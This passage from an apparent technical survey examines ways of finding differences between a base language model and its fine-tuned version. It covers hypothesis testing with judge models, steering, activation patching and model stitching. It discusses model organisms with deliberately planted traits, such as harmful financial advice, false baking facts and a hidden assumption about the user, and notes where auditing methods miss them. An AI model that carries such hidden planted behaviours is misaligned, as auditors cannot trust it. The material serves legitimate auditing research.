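Kempf and colleagues propose that a good hypothesis should hold on unseen data, be interesting, and be neither too narrow nor too broad. Both methods generated hypotheses from answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and the researchers tested these hypotheses on 500 other prompts. For each pair of answers, a judge model decided which one showed the behaviour more, or that neither did. The judge was not told which model the hypothesis named. Frequency f is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared,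 and accuracy a is the share of those prompts on which the judge picked the predicted model. Three language models rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was.

Earlier work had used a single score, which amounts to the share of correct verdicts minus the share of wrong ones:

fa − f(1 − a) = f(2a − 1).

This score mixes how often a behaviour occurs with how reliably it distinguishes the models. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time.

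The first hypothesis is better evidence of a real difference than the second. On 500 prompts, the first is right 50 times out of 50, which guessing would almost never achieve. The second is right 275 times out of 500, which guessing would equal or beat about once in 70 attempts. If a method proposed 40 such hypotheses and all were false, there would be about a 44% chance that at least one did as well as the second, assuming independent verdicts.

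For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 prompts. The hypothesis that it gives shorter answers had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%. Their combined scores would be 0.03 and 0.73, so an auditor who ranked hypotheses by that score would see the change in length long before the harmful advice. Both differences were real. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original.

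Across three pairs of models, the two methods produced hypotheses of similar accuracy, frequency and interest. The language model reading the answers produced more abstract hypotheses, and only this method detected the difference in length. The autoencoder's hypotheses more often concerned particular words or symbols. Both methods found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview version's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's.

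Neither found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume its user is female. Both instead reported shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken answers, which were real side effects of the training. The model never stated its assumption in the collected answers, so reading them more carefully wouldn't have helped. ADL's lead over an agent without internal access suggests that activations can reveal such hidden changes, but that comparison used model organisms with unusually strong traces.

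Testing on new prompts rules out patterns that appeared in the first sample by chance, but not a consistent misreading. Kempf and colleagues used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to help form the hypotheses and to judge them, so it could misread the evidence the same way at both stages. Counting tokens or tables avoids that problem, but only works for behaviours that can be counted. A failed prediction doesn't prove that a latent is spurious, since two models can differ internally without behaving differently on the chosen prompts.

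### Steering and patching

Steering tests whether a latent's direction affects behaviour. In the simplest case, the rest of the network computes a weighted sum w·h of the activations h. Adding s times the direction d gives

w·(h + sd) = w·h + s(w·d).

The added term depends on how the later layers respond to d, not on how often the model produces d on its own. A base model and its fine-tuned version usually have similar later layers, so a direction that steers one may well steer the other.

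In one example from *Delta-Crosscoder*, a model organism had learned false facts about baking, including that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The crosscoder found a latent that responded to words such as "cake", "temperature" and "450". Adding its direction made the fine-tuned model bring up oven temperatures in answers to unrelated questions. This effect alone does not show that the latent is specific to the fine-tuned model, because steering with it also changed the base model's answer about the 450°F claim, from correctly rejecting it to endorsing it.

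The same happened with a latent for harmful advice, which the researchers interpret as a capability that is present but normally inactive in the base model. The base model's later layers may instead respond to a direction that its earlier layers never produce. Steering cannot distinguish between these explanations. A more direct test would be to measure how strongly the direction occurs in the base model's own activations on a wide range of text.

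A direction's failure to steer the other model is not conclusive either. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, steering with the latent for American exceptionalism strongly changed Llama's answers, but Qwen's stayed at 20%, the lowest possible rating. As with the exclusivity score, the cause could be a poor conversion of the direction from Llama to Qwen.

Test results also depend on the prompts. The cat organism's latent had only weak and inconsistent effects on open questions. But when the researchers subtracted the latent's direction and asked the model for its favourite animal, it stopped mentioning cats and answered that it had no favourite. Had they used only open questions, they would have dismissed a latent that does affect the planted preference.

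Patching replaces some of one model's activations with another's. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) warns that this can mislead when the patched state is unlike anything the model normally produces, or when it activates a pathway that is usually dormant. The damage from an unusual state can be mistaken for the effect of a particular feature.

Minder and colleagues controlled for such damage by replacing activations along other directions as well as the ADL direction. Each of these other directions was the difference between the base model's activations at two random positions in chat text. Replacing activations along them had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama, but a larger effect in Gemma 3 1B, where fine-tuning had moved the activations further from the original. For Gemma, they therefore could not separate the trace's effect on ordinary web text from general disruption.

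*Same Targets, Different Computation* uses a different control, which replaces a model's late layers. Let Y(E, L) be a measured behaviour when the early layers come from model E and the late layers from model L. With base model A and fine-tuned model B, the comparison is

[Y(B, B) − Y(B, A)] − [Y(A, B) − Y(A, A)].

Suppose the four combinations refuse harmful requests 90%, 60%, 10% and 5% of the time, in the order of the formula. Using the fine-tuned late layers raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points when the early layers are also fine-tuned, but by only 5 when the early layers come from the base model. The other 25 points depend on combining the early and late changes. A researcher who tested the late layers only in the fine-tuned model would have attributed all 30 points to them.

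If steering a model with a latent has a much larger effect than steering it with comparable random directions, the latent is relevant to that model. This does not show that the other model lacks the latent's concept, even if the effect is large and has an obvious meaning.

### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. The researcher takes the early layers of network f and the late layers of network g, and joins them with a small trained layer:

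output = g_late(T(f_early(x))), where T(a) = Wa + b.

Only W and b change during training. Many researchers have concluded that the two representations are similar if the joined network performs about as well as g. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found that image networks with different random starting points could often be stitched this way without significant loss of performance. This looked like strong evidence that differences between training runs are superficial.

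In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) used a trained layer to connect a late layer of one small network to a much earlier layer of another, and the combined network still reached high accuracy. They suspected that the trained layer was producing activations that happened to give the right answers, rather than recreating those the receiving network normally computes at that point.

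Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, confirmed this. They trained ten ResNets and ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and compared two ways of training T. Task training adjusts T until the joined network classifies images correctly. Direct matching trains T to reproduce g's own activations on the same image. The researchers then checked how often each measure scored a layer as most similar to itself, or to the layer at the same depth in another network.

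| Measure | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Same depth, ResNet | Same depth, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task training (accuracy) | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching, direct matching (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching (remaining mismatch) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

When the stitching map T was trained on the task, some other layer often scored higher than the layer itself. In most cases, a detector trained at each layer to spot unfamiliar activations could separate the stitched activations almost completely from normal ones. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where T initially left the activations unchanged.

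In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) went further and stitched together networks that had no relevant information in common. They stitched a network trained to recognise plain patches of colour to one trained on greyscale handwritten digits. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, while the digit network scored 99% on its own task. When they stitched a network trained on ten kinds of photograph into a birdsong network just before the final layer, the result scored 88% on the photographs, while the birdsong network scored 78% on birdsong.

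One test replaced the first network with clusters of random numbers, one cluster per class, and fed them into a classifier for ImageNet photographs. The classifier scored below 5% when the clusters were fed in at the two earliest points, but 97% to 100% at later ones. It scores 76% on real photographs.

This is possible because the stitch relies on the clusters of activations being well separated, not on what they represent. Suppose a layer's activations form ten tight clusters with centres c₁ to c₁₀. If the centres do not all fit in a space of fewer than nine dimensions, then for any ten targets, some W and b will send each centre to its target. The stitch can therefore send the cluster for red to activations that the digit network classifies as 0, and the cluster for green to activations it classifies as 1. Smith and colleagues also stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitch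 to label every digit as the next one up. This worked too, especially in later layers.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to detect such false agreement by using images that differ in ways the first network ignores. For each image x, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the result, x′, produces almost the same activations as x in the first network. They train T to reproduce the second network's response to x′, then test it on ordinary images. If both networks rely on the same information, the second should respond to x′ much as it does to x, and the stitch should work. Otherwise, T learns responses that are wrong for x.

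One network had learned to classify images by a coloured pixel that indicated the class. Under ordinary stitching, its deep layers appeared highly similar to those of a normal classifier, but agreement fell to chance with the altered images.

The new test also changed an earlier conclusion. In 2023 Balogh and Jelasity found that ordinary image classifiers are functionally similar to robust ones, which are trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image. Under the new test, the two kinds differed. Two robust networks agreed more than either a mixed pair or two ordinary networks, so the difference in training does not fully explain the mixed pairs' lower scores. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they point out that no independent measure of functional similarity exists to check their results against.

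Language models from the same family can often be joined without training a layer to connect them. *Represented but misread* (2026) combined the lower layers of a base model with the upper layers of its post-trained version, and the reverse. Every combination wrote fluent text, although CKA between the two versions at the position where the model forms its answer ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, depending on the model and layer. Fluency was therefore too easy a test to reveal differences between the two versions' representations.

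A test of one behaviour can also be too easy to pass. *Representational Inertia* (2026) found that stitched models returned to the base model's behaviour in four pairs of base and fine-tuned models. But in two of those pairs, a judge model rated only about half of the outputs as closer to the base model's text than to the fine-tuned model's.

A successful stitch shows that the first network's activations contain the distinctions needed for the task, but it does not show whether the two networks draw those distinctions from the same information. A failed stitch is harder to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity accept it as evidence that two layers are functionally different, while Smith and colleagues object that training may not have found a suitable map. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) supports the objection, at least for large vision models. It found that independently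 trained models can be stitched reliably, but only if the connecting layer is trained appropriately.
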